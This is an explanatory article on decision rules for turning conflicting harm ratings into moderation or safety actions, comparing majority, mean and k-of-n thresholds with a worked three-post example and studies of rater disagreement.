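# Decision Rules for Moderation and Safety When People Disagree About Harm

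## What do disagreeing harm ratings tell a decision-maker?

A harm rating is one person's judgment of how harmful, toxic or unsafe an item is, given as a yes/no answer or a score on a scale. The item may be a social media post, a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply. Organisations that have to act on such items usually ask several people to rate each one, and the ratings often conflict. A decision rule is a fixed procedure for turning those conflicting ratings into one action, such as leaving a post up, removing it, attaching a warning, or sending it to another reviewer. The rule may follow the average score or the majority, or it may be stricter and require only a few objections to restrict an item.

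Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, list three groups whose judgments enter platform moderation: crowd workers who label examples for training automated classifiers, professional moderators who make removal decisions, and ordinary users who flag posts. Automation changes where in the process people make these judgments but doesn't eliminate them. In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would take over most of the review work that contract moderators had done for Facebook and Instagram, while people would keep the complex cases and help to train and evaluate the systems, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026). Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) that by November Meta employees were complaining that the systems took down posts they should have left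 alone, and that the company replied that the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. Counting mistakes requires a right answer for every post, and where people disagree about a post, someone needs a decision rule to choose that answer.

AI developers also rely on harm ratings. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes its content filter, OpenAI acknowledges that annotators' backgrounds and experiences may shape how they label toxic language. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that safety labels serve as training data, as the reward signal during training, and as the answer key in evaluations. Some raters are now language models, and they also disagree. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label the same chatbot replies as safe or unsafe,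 every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them.

### Notation and the two errors

Suppose *n* raters judge an item. Any rating at or above a chosen level counts as an objection, and *p* is the share of raters who object. If the raters belong to groups, *p_g* is the share who object within group *g*, which has *n_g* members. The overall share is then the average of the group shares, weighted by size:

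*p* = Σ (*n_g* / *n*) × *p_g*

A group that makes up a quarter of the raters can add at most 25 percentage points to *p*, the share of raters who object, even when every member objects. The threshold *t* is the value that *p*, or in some rules the average score, must reach before the rule acts. Which scores count as objections is also a choice, and it is easy to overlook. On a scale from 0 to 4, counting scores of 2 and above can give a higher *p* than counting only 3s and 4s.

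A rule can go wrong in two ways. Over-blocking means removing or refusing content that the platform or developer should have allowed. Under-protection means leaving up content that seriously harms some people, usually because others did not object. For a fixed set of ratings, lowering *t* can only add to the items the rule blocks, so it tends to reduce under-protection but increase over-blocking.

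Choosing a decision rule is a separate step from gathering or modelling the ratings, because neither of those determines what should happen to an item. Gathering produces a rating distribution, which is all the ratings an item received, before they are merged into one label. Modelling predicts how other people would have rated the item.

### How far raters disagree

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to show how opinions are distributed when people disagree. Two datasets with far more ratings per item show this more clearly, and later sections discuss both again.

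*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects safety ratings of conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The main set has 350 conversations of at most five turns. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across combinations of age group and ethnicity, and every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The raters answered 16 safety questions on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and policy violations. A "yes" to any question made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so each verdict already reflects a strict rule before the raters' verdicts are combined. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104 ratings per conversation and 36,400 in all. Just over 60 percent of these were safe, 33 percent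 unsafe and 6 percent unsure. A companion set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

Those overall percentages do not prove that people disagreed about the same conversation, since everyone could have rated the same third of the conversations unsafe. A comparison with in-house safety experts gives clearer evidence of disagreement. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 percent of the 350 conversations. In 30 percent, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4 percent the reverse. These were hostile conversations, sampled so that about half carried an earlier "unsafe" label, and ordinary chatbot traffic would presumably show less disagreement.

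Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed *PluriHarms* to find disagreement about harm. They had a language model write 62,612 requests to an AI assistant, ranging from plainly benign to plainly harmful, and then selected 150, heavily favoring the middle of the range. One hundred US raters scored all 150 on a scale from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about trafficking children. Raters were to use their own values and judgment for scores in between.

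Raters agreed well on clear cases. A few unmistakably harmful requests, included as a check, averaged 92, and a few unmistakably harmless ones averaged about 7. Scores varied most for requests of medium to fairly high intended harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Because Li and colleagues over-sampled requests in this range, PluriHarms can show what disagreement looks like where it is common, but not how common it is overall.

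In their data, GPT-4.1 missed a rater's scores by about 20 points on average after seeing 100 of that rater's other scores, and by about 25 after seeing the averages of all raters instead. Individual scores can therefore be predicted better, but even perfect predictions would only give the decision-maker a hundred different scores for a request that the assistant must either answer or refuse.

### Why raters disagree

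Raters can disagree about harm because some are careless, some lack context, the policy does not cover the case, or their values and experience differ. Better quality control reduces carelessness, showing raters more of the conversation gives them context, and rewriting the policy can fill the gap, but none of these makes people with different values agree.

Carelessness is the easiest to screen for, at least when it is obvious. Aroyo and colleagues removed people who raced through the task or gave every conversation the same label, and Li and colleagues excluded 8 of 108 participants for failing attention checks. But some ratings that pass such screening still don't reflect stable opinions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PluriHarms for pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. Although the raters had passed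 the attention checks, the same rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

Such instability can change outcomes. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. In their appendix, which simulates panels of five, 17 prompts flip when the panel comes only from the steadier half of the raters, and 11 flip when it comes only from the less steady half. (The total is 28 of 150, so the 18.6 percent figure seems to count both.) The steadier raters were also stricter, so the filter moves the result toward blocking. The measure calls for some caution, because it treats a rater as inconsistent when their scores within one theme, such as child harm, vary about as much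 as their scores on randomly chosen prompts. A rater who separates mild from severe requests within a theme could look inconsistent, and the filter would then remove careful raters along with erratic ones.

The best figures on missing context come from a related task. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied doctors who judged whether a chatbot's medical answers met set criteria. The doctors disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, but the typical case had only two doctors, and adding more would have revealed more disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. This supports giving raters more information, but these information gaps explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.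 Most of the rest was specific to individual cases and not explained by any measured feature.

Gaps in the policy are harder to distinguish from carelessness. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive, though they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts labeled such replies safe, but the policy did not specify whether deflection is good enough, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the objection had some merit. They also warn that there is no sharp line between ambiguity and conflict over values, because clarifying a policy often means choosing whose values it will reflect.

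People who understand the task can still disagree because their values differ. In the same data, Millennial raters tended to object when a chatbot answered a flat-earth believer with friendly remarks about nature, and older raters tended not to. Such differences may be the main source of disagreement about offensive language. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites work by Sandri and colleagues that sorted disagreements into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the most common. Expertise doesn't necessarily remove these differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) documents disagreement among experts who tested mental-health AI, and attributes it to their different professional frameworks and norms.

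With few raters, nobody can tell these sources of disagreement apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which analyses hate-speech data with three raters per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may reflect a real difference in standards or one person's misreading. The majority rating also depends on which raters are drawn. If a third of all possible raters would object to a post, a random panel of three will contain two or more objectors about 26 percent of the time.

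### Two readings of a rating

Even a careful, well-informed rating can mean two things. It may be evidence about a shared fact, typically whether the item breaks a stated rule, or a report of harm that the item causes the rater or the rater's group.

Suppose five people object to a post and fifteen do not. If the ratings are evidence about a fact, somebody is mistaken, and the fifteen are a reason to doubt the five. Adding raters should bring the total closer to the truth, as long as their errors are not all in the same direction. If the ratings are reports of harm, all twenty people may be right. That fifteen people are unhurt is no evidence that the other five are, and adding fifty more unhurt people would lower *p* without helping anyone the post hurts.

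Even on the factual reading, ratings need not all count equally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats stated preferences as information about what matters, and points out that the people most affected by a harm tend to know more about its effects. For example, a member of the group that a coded insult targets is more likely to recognise the code, so a decision-maker can give that member's rating extra weight as better evidence, without holding that the member's hurt has a special claim. The harm reading does not always favour those who object, either. A person can sincerely report distress at a post that a platform has good reason to keep, and removing it may hurt somebody else.

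How to interpret disagreement between raters depends partly on what the organisation asked them to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish between asking raters for their own beliefs and asking them to apply one written standard. In their experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

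| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The criteria question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Detailed guidelines raised it sharply. The bottom row matters as much, because it shows that raters who are asked about criteria but given too few of them answer with personal opinions. An organisation may then mistake those opinions for findings about its rule. High agreement under a detailed policy shows that people can apply the policy consistently, but they may still find different things hurtful.

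Neither DICES nor PluriHarms fits neatly into one of these readings. DICES raters judged whether a reply contained various kinds of unsafe content, which sounds like a factual question, while PluriHarms raters judged harm by their own values. Neither group was asked whether the content had harmed them, so using their ratings as reports of injury takes an extra assumption. That assumption is large for PluriHarms, where the imagined victims are mostly third parties. Objecting to content also differs from wanting it removed. Chen and Lee found that some groups asked for removal more often than others without perceiving more toxicity in the same comments.

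Group membership may do little to predict a rating unless the content concerns the group. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits on their own accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in scores, while features of the request accounted for about 27 percent. A *p_g* may therefore carry little information for an arbitrary demographic group but a great deal for the people a post is about.

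### Three posts

The following sections test each decision rule on one invented example. Twenty raters, five of whom belong to the group the posts concern, score posts from 0 to 4. A score of 2 or more counts as an objection. Post A is a coded insult against the group. Post B is a joke in the group's reclaimed language, words that began as slurs but that members now use among themselves. Post C criticises a policy.

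| | Post A: coded insult | Post B: reclaimed joke | Post C: policy criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the 5 members | all give 4 | all give 0 | one gives 2, four give 0 |
| Scores from the 15 others | three give 2, twelve give 0 | eleven give 2, four give 0 | one gives 2, fourteen give 0 |
| *p_g*, members | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| *p_g*, others | 20% | 73% | 7% |
| *p*, all raters | 40% | 55% | 10% |
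| Mean score | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

For post A, the weighted average is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 20% = 40%. The twelve outsiders who gave it 0 may not know the code, or they may know it and consider it minor; their scores would be the same either way. The eleven who objected to post B may have taken a familiar slur at face value, perhaps believing they were defending the people who wrote the joke. The example assumes that post A seriously harms the group and that posts B and C are acceptable speech, so leaving A up is under-protection and removing B or C is over-blocking.

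## When is the majority or the average a good rule?

The majority rule blocks an item when more than half of its raters object. The mean rule blocks an item when its average score reaches a cut-off. If raters give only yes/no answers, coded 1 and 0, the average is *p*, the share who object, so the two rules can differ only in their cut-offs. With graded scores, they can give opposite results.

Objectors make up 40 percent of the raters for post A, the coded insult, and 55 percent for post B, the reclaimed joke, so the majority rule leaves the insult up and removes the joke. A mean rule with a cut-off of 1.2 does the reverse, because post A averages 1.3 and post B averages 1.1. The majority rule counts only how many people object, while the mean rule also counts how strongly they object. Post A's eight objectors give it a total of 26 points, while post B's eleven give it only 22. Neither rule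 removes post C.

The mean rule handles all three posts correctly, but only narrowly. A cut-off of 1.0 would block both A and B, and a cut-off of 1.4 would block neither. The result also depends on treating a score of 4 as twice as bad as a 2. On a scale that stopped at 3, post A's average would fall to 1.05 and post B would rank as more harmful. The majority rule also depends on how scores are treated. If only 3s and 4s count as objections, nobody objects to post B and the rule blocks nothing.

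The scale also measures only how harmful raters find a post, not how much they would mind its removal. A rater who wouldn't notice the joke's removal gives it a 0, and so does the member who wrote it. With a cut-off of 1.2, using the mean rule amounts to assuming that removing any post does 1.2 points of harm per rater, no matter who wrote it.

Counting intensity also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. If one of post B's eleven objectors raised their rating from 2 to 4, the average would reach 1.2 and the joke would come down. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, prove that in a choice between two options, any rule that treats everyone alike and never rewards anyone for misstating their view has to ignore intensity and respond only to the number of people on each side. Exaggeration is a bigger concern with users who flag posts they want removed than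 with paid annotators who don't know the cut-off and so have little to gain from it.

### If ratings are evidence

The best-known argument for the majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right, and the voters' errors are independent. Then the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For example, if each rater is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent.

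These figures are averages over close votes and lopsided ones. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right once the votes are in. It depends only on *c* and on the margin *d*, the number of votes by which the majority leads:

chance that the majority is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *c*) / *c*)^*d*)

With 14 voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 94 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time after an 8–6 split.

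Post B's raters split 11–9, which is also a margin of two, so the formula gives an 84.5 percent chance that the joke is harmful. Post A's raters split 12–8 against blocking, which gives a 97 percent chance that the insult is harmless. Both verdicts are wrong in the example because the theorem's conditions don't hold for these posts.

One condition concerns how common harmful posts are. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the majority makes the fewest errors of any rule when raters are independent and equally accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand. On most platforms harmless posts presumably far outnumber harmful ones. If only one in ten of the posts that raters see is harmful, an 11–9 vote to block implies a 38 percent chance that the post is harmful, and the platform would make fewer mistakes by leaving such posts up. (The proof also counts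 both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and unequal costs would move the threshold again.)

Raters who never speak to each other can still violate the independence assumption by making the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and language among the causes. If the eleven people who objected to post B all misread it for the same reason, their objections are closer to one piece of evidence than to eleven.

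Correlated errors can reduce a panel's value drastically. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine AI judges were wrong on the same items. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

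effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Nine judges with this correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Human raters from varied backgrounds may well be less alike than language models, but a pool of people who all lack the same knowledge has the same weakness.

The problem with post A is the raters' competence. People may be right more often than not about posts in general and still be wrong more often than right about coded insults. When they are, Condorcet's arithmetic implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate. Suppose raters are drawn at random from a large population in which 40 percent would recognise post A as harmful. A single rater catches the insult 40 percent of the time, a majority of three 35 percent, and a majority of five 32 percent. A very large panel would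 almost never catch it. If all the raters belonged to the group, the same majority rule would catch it easily.

The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes, such as whether a post breaks a detailed written rule. It therefore suits a panel that applies clear guidelines to posts that need no special background to understand. It is much less useful where raters judge harm by their own values.

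Similarly, averaging cancels errors only if they fall on both sides of the truth. The PluriHarms ratings give some reason to doubt that they do. Ghafouri and colleagues report a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score, meaning that less consistent raters tended to be more lenient. If inconsistency is a form of error, it pulls the average down, and adding more raters of the same kind won't correct it. But the correlation doesn't prove that the stricter, more consistent raters are right, since raters can be consistently too strict.

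### If ratings are votes

A majority can have a claim to decide even when its view is not good evidence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which concerns the ratings that developers use to train chatbots, contrasts treating raters as sources of evidence with treating them as holders of authority. Raters with authority, like voters, have some right to determine what counts as harmful because of who they are, within a reasonable understanding of the word.

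If every vote has equal weight, the majority rule leaves the fewest people disagreeing with the decision. For a single post, this is because the side that loses the vote disagrees, and under majority rule that is the smaller side. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved the general version, a result due to the political scientist Douglas Rae. The theorem assumes that committee members vote independently and considers a member who doesn't know how anyone will vote in future. Among rules that require a fixed number of votes to pass a motion, only simple majority minimises the chance that this member will oppose a motion that passes or support one that fails.

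The three posts show this argument's strength and weakness. We can roughly measure disagreement with a decision by counting the raters who objected to a post that stays up or did not object to a post that comes down.

| Disagreements over the three posts | Majority rule (blocks B) | Mean rule, cut-off 1.2 (blocks A) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Other raters | 8 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
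| All raters | 19 of 60 | 25 of 60 |

The majority rule produces less disagreement overall, even though it handles two of the three posts wrongly. But most of that disagreement comes from the same five people, who lose 73 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for everyone else. Taylor's committee member could accept majority rule as a fair gamble, expecting to win more often than lose, but members of a group regularly targeted with coded insults can predict that they will lose.

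The other weakness of majority rule is that it gives everyone equal weight, however much they have at stake. Schmitz and Tröger study people who don't yet know which option they will prefer or how strongly. Majority rule gives everyone the best prospects if preferences are independent, or if one person's strong preference makes similar preferences in others more likely. It can fail when people in the minority tend to have more at stake than people in the majority. They show that in such cases a rule that follows only large majorities, and otherwise tosses a coin, can improve everyone's prospects. Few platforms would decide removals by coin toss, but the result is a reason not to always let a narrow majority decide.

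Suppose the scores for post A measured real losses on a common scale. If the insult stayed up, its eight objectors would lose 26 points in total. Following the majority would be better only if the other twelve raters would lose more than that from its removal, or about 2.2 points each on average. That seems unlikely, since they may not even have understood the insult, although their zeros don't rule it out.

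Majority rule also has a purely procedural argument in its favor. As Schmitz and Tröger recount, Kenneth May showed in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when votes change. The first two properties are attractive in an election but questionable in moderation, because a post may concern some raters far more than others, and wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving it up can do very different amounts of damage.

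### What majority labels leave out

Despite these problems, majority voting is the usual way to settle disagreements between annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that it is one of the main places where demographic discrimination occurs, and that it typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. But average differences between groups are often modest. In the US data that Chen and Lee analysed, the predicted chance of wanting the same comment removed was 33 percent for women and 30 percent for men. A three-point gap will seldom reverse a majority by itself. The losses from majority voting are likely to be concentrated in particular kinds of content, and two studies from 2026 try to identify which kinds.

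*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. The test set contained 950 disputed posts. On 405 of these (42.6 percent), the raters were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and none chose "normal".

Misreading doesn't seem to explain most of these disputes. Raters highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 73 percent of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, sometimes exactly. The study concludes that raters drew the line between offence and hatred in different places, although three raters per post are too few to show whether culture or personal temperament explains the difference.

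The 405 disputes matter on a platform that removes only hate speech, because they decide whether a post stays up. They don't affect the outcome on a platform that removes both offensive and hateful posts, because every rater's label leads to removal. In the study, raters also disagreed more often about posts labelled offensive (68 percent) than about posts labelled hateful (51 percent) or normal (36 percent). Some of this difference is expected, because "offensive" is the middle category and a rater can depart from it in either direction.

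Oesterling and colleagues looked for entire safety standards that majority labels leave out. Using the DICES safety ratings, they took the majority verdict of all raters and of each demographic group. They fitted simple rules to each set of verdicts, such as "unsafe if the chatbot gives friendly encouragement and the user states a falsehood". They then searched for conversations that a group had called unsafe but the overall majority had called safe, and that only the group's own rules would flag.

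Most groups had such conversations. The rules explained less of the dissent among women, White raters, Gen Z raters and college graduates. These were the largest groups in their categories, and the overall majority already reflected their standards. Comparing groups gave some idea of their standards. For instance, college-educated raters objected when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which one could take as medical advice, but raters with a high-school education or less did not.

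This is good evidence that majority labels can discard consistent judgments as well as random noise. However, the fitted rules can only add reasons to call a reply unsafe, so the method can reveal an overlooked insult like post A but not a wrongly condemned joke like post B. The method also hides dissent within groups, because each group's verdict is itself a majority vote. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences.

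### Merging ratings before training

An organisation can apply the majority or the mean at two points. When it decides what to do about a post, it can use the rule to turn people's ratings of that post into an action. It can also use the rule before training a classifier, to merge the ratings of each of thousands of example posts into a single label. The classifier then learns from those labels to score new posts that nobody has rated.

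Merging ratings before training is harder to undo. A classifier trained on majority labels would learn from post A that the coded insult is acceptable and from post B that the joke is harmful. If it then gives a new coded insult a harm score near zero, lowering the threshold won't reliably flag the posts that members of the group would object to, because the training labels didn't record their objections. Soft labels record the share of raters who chose each answer, so they would show that 40 percent called A harmful and 55 percent called B harmful. The organisation can still choose its threshold later, but it can't tell from the 40 percent that every member of the group objected. To know that, it has to keep each person's ratings, or at least each group's.

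Researchers now treat predicting the whole distribution of answers and predicting each annotator's answer as separate problems. The competition *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) asked entrants to do either. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that knowing raters' demographics or survey responses improved predictions of their individual ratings by about 10 percent. Individual predictions can also improve a majority rule. In tests that hid 20 to 40 percent of the labels, *QuMAB* (2025) predicted the missing answers from each annotator's past behaviour and then took the majority. This worked better than taking the majority of the remaining labels, which can depend on who rated which item.

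Keeping annotators' disagreement in the training data doesn't guarantee a better classifier. The HateXplain study trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018: one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one that made a separate prediction for each of 106 annotators and then averaged the predictions.

| Training method | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive disputes |
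|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate annotators, then averaged | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Soft labels brought no significant gain in accuracy, and modelling annotators separately made accuracy on disputed posts slightly worse. But accuracy was still scored against a single label per post. When raters split two to one, a model that agreed with the dissenting rater was marked wrong, even though another panel of three might well have produced a different majority. The drop from 80 to 58 percent therefore reflects unstable labels as well as poor model performance. The last column may matter more to a decision-maker, because the third model was much less confident in its errors, which would make it easier to identify posts that need a person's attention.

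The third model also merged its predictions before answering. As *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges, averaging over all annotators can obscure minority views that the model has learned. The experiment therefore tested only one rule, the mean, on individually modelled raters. A rule that gave some groups more weight might have done better or worse.

Other work on soft labels fits this explanation. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a model should learn the full distribution of human answers, and credits soft labels with better-calibrated confidence and generalisation. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), single labels gave the best score on a standard accuracy measure, while soft labels weighted by intensity came closer to the annotators' uncertainty. Which method looks better depends largely on whether the test measures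 how well a model picks one answer or how well it reproduces the spread of human answers.

A larger experiment reached a result more favourable to keeping disagreement. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies to gender-related prompts, scoring toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-and-reply pairs, and raters differed in some way on 85 percent of the pairs. Ali and colleagues then retrained seven language models to be less toxic, using five versions of the toxicity ratings. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the retrained models' replies from 0 to 1.

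| Treatment of disagreement | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings, rounded to a point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than majority voting did. Part of that advantage may come from the amount of data, since three ratings of a reply provide more training examples than one merged label. Full consensus probably did poorly because raters agreed completely on so few items. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both give each item one label. Averaging still reduced toxicity by about 45 percent more than majority voting did, nearly matching the result of keeping every rating.

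The likely reason is specific to this design. When three people use a five-point scale, they can easily give three different scores, and the "majority" label is then a random choice among them. This would explain why majority voting did barely better than using a single rater. It says little about a yes/no majority of twenty. A second comparison supports the value of graded scores more directly: when Ali and colleagues kept every rating but reduced the five-point scale to two answers, the drop in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198. (They discarded neutral ratings in the two-answer version, so it also had less data.)

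These comparisons show that handling disagreement differently in training data can change a model's behaviour, and that averaging preserved more useful information than majority voting when there were few raters and a fine rating scale. They don't test rules for blocking posts or refusing requests. Decision-makers also need to know whether a model's replies are helpful, because a chatbot that politely refused every question about gender would get very low toxicity scores. And since GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of toxicity throughout, its scores don't show whether the people who objected to the original replies would find the new ones any better.

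## How many objections should be enough to block?

The majority rule is one of the *k*-of-*n* rules, which block an item when at least *k* of its *n* raters object. If *k* is 1, a single objection is enough, and the rule is called the any-rater rule. If *k* equals *n*, the rule blocks only what every rater objects to. A *k*-of-*n* rule is a minority veto if it can block an item when fewer than half of the raters object.

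Of the 20 raters in the running example, 8 object to post A (the coded insult), 11 to post B (the reclaimed joke) and 2 to post C (the policy criticism).

| Objections required, out of 20 | Posts blocked | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A, B and C | B and C wrongly blocked |
| 3 to 8 | A and B | B wrongly blocked |
| 9 to 11 | B | B wrongly blocked, A missed |
| 12 to 20 | None | A missed |

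The any-rater rule blocks all three posts. A 35 percent threshold, or 7 objections, blocks A and B. No value of *k* removes the insult and keeps the joke, because more people object to the joke. Any threshold therefore makes at least one mistake here, and the choice between the mistake in the second row and the one in the last row depends on which is worse.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose first that ratings are evidence about whether an item is harmful, and let *q* be the probability that it is, given the ratings. A wrong block costs *c_over* and a missed harm costs *c_under*. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *c_over*, and leaving the item up has an expected cost of *q* × *c_under*. Blocking is cheaper when

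*q* > *c_over* / (*c_over* + *c_under*)

If missing a harm and wrongly blocking are equally bad, the platform should block when harm is more likely than not. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrong block, it should block when the probability of harm is above 10 percent. If a wrong block is three times as bad as a missed harm, it should block only above 75 percent. The formula assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that the platform can only block or allow, so adding a milder action such as a warning would change the calculation.

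It is tempting to read the 10 percent figure as "block when 10 percent of raters object". But *q* is the probability that the item is harmful, while *p* is the share of people who object to it. To get from *p* to *q*, a platform has to know how common harmful items are, how often raters object to harmful items (*h*), and how often they object to harmless ones (*f*). If raters judge independently, then after *k* objections

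odds of harm = prior odds × (*h* / *f*)^*k* × ((1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*))^(*n* − *k*)

where the prior odds are the odds before anyone has rated the item. If one item in ten is harmful, they are 1 to 9.

Suppose 20 raters are each right 70 percent of the time about both harmful and harmless posts, so that *h* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.3. If 10 of them object, their votes cancel out and the probability of harm stays at 10 percent. With 9 objections it falls to 2 percent, and with 11 it rises to 38 percent. A platform that considers missed harm nine times as bad as a wrong block should therefore require 11 objections, which is majority rule. Its concern about missed harm lowers the threshold, but the rarity of harmful posts raises it by the same amount.

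The answer is very different for coded insults. Suppose only 40 percent of raters recognise one, while 5 percent object to a harmless post. The chance of harm is then 2 percent with three objections out of 20 but 23 percent with four, so the same platform should block at four. With eight objections, as post A received, harm would be almost certain.

It is hard to know which set of figures applies. To estimate *h* and *f*, the platform needs a sample of posts whose status someone has already settled, and it has to recognise that a new post resembles them. Multiplying the evidence from each objector also overstates it when objectors share a misreading, as they may with post B.

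Some disputes may have no probability to estimate. The hate-speech raters in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, for example, agreed on the evidence but drew the line in different places. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments with their context, annotators reviewed and classified their disagreements. Many were errors or cases where more than one answer was correct. Most of the rest were subjective, meaning that annotators disagreed with a colleague's reading but accepted it as valid. If a third of raters object to a comment in a subjective dispute, that fraction measures how common the stricter reading is among them, not the probability that the comment is toxic.

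### If objections report harm

When ratings report harm, the platform can compare what objectors would suffer if the item stayed up with what everyone else would lose if it came down. Let *H* be the average harm to an objector and *L* the average loss to each of the others. Blocking does less total damage when *k* × *H* is greater than (*n* − *k*) × *L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*)

This threshold has the same form as the earlier one, but here the share of objectors is the right quantity to compare with it. If the harm to each objector is nine times the loss to each other person, blocking is justified once more than 10 percent object. The any-rater rule is the extreme case in which nobody else loses anything from blocking. The calculation assumes that the panel resembles the people the decision affects, including the author and the readers who would have liked the post.

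Suppose that removing any of the three posts harms each non-objector by 1 point on the raters' scale from 0 to 4. Leaving post A up would harm its objectors by a total of 26 points, and removing it would harm the others by 12, so it should come down. The joke, post B, should also come down, because it would harm its objectors by 22 points and removing it would harm the others by 9. Post C should stay up, because it would harm its two objectors by only 4 points and removing it would harm the other 18 raters by 18.

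The joke is the group's own humour, and the verdict on it changes if the five group members would each lose 4 points from its removal. The total loss would then be 24 points, so the post should stay up. The platform would have to ask about these losses, since harm ratings don't record them.

Adding up harms also allows many small losses to outweigh a severe one. If five people each lose 4 points and 100 readers each lose a quarter of a point, the readers' total loss of 25 points outweighs the five people's 20. Someone who thinks no number of minor inconveniences justifies a serious injury will reject this method, whatever values of *H* and *L* it uses.

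### Why panel size matters

The any-rater rule blocks an item if even one rater objects, so the number of raters can affect the outcome as much as the content does. If each rater independently has a 10 percent chance of objecting, the rule blocks the item with probability 1 − 0.9^*n*, where *n* is the number of raters. That is 41 percent with 5 raters and 88 percent with 20.

| Rule | 5 raters | 20 raters | 100 raters |
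|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Two objections block | 8% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% of raters must object | 41% | 13% | 0.2% |

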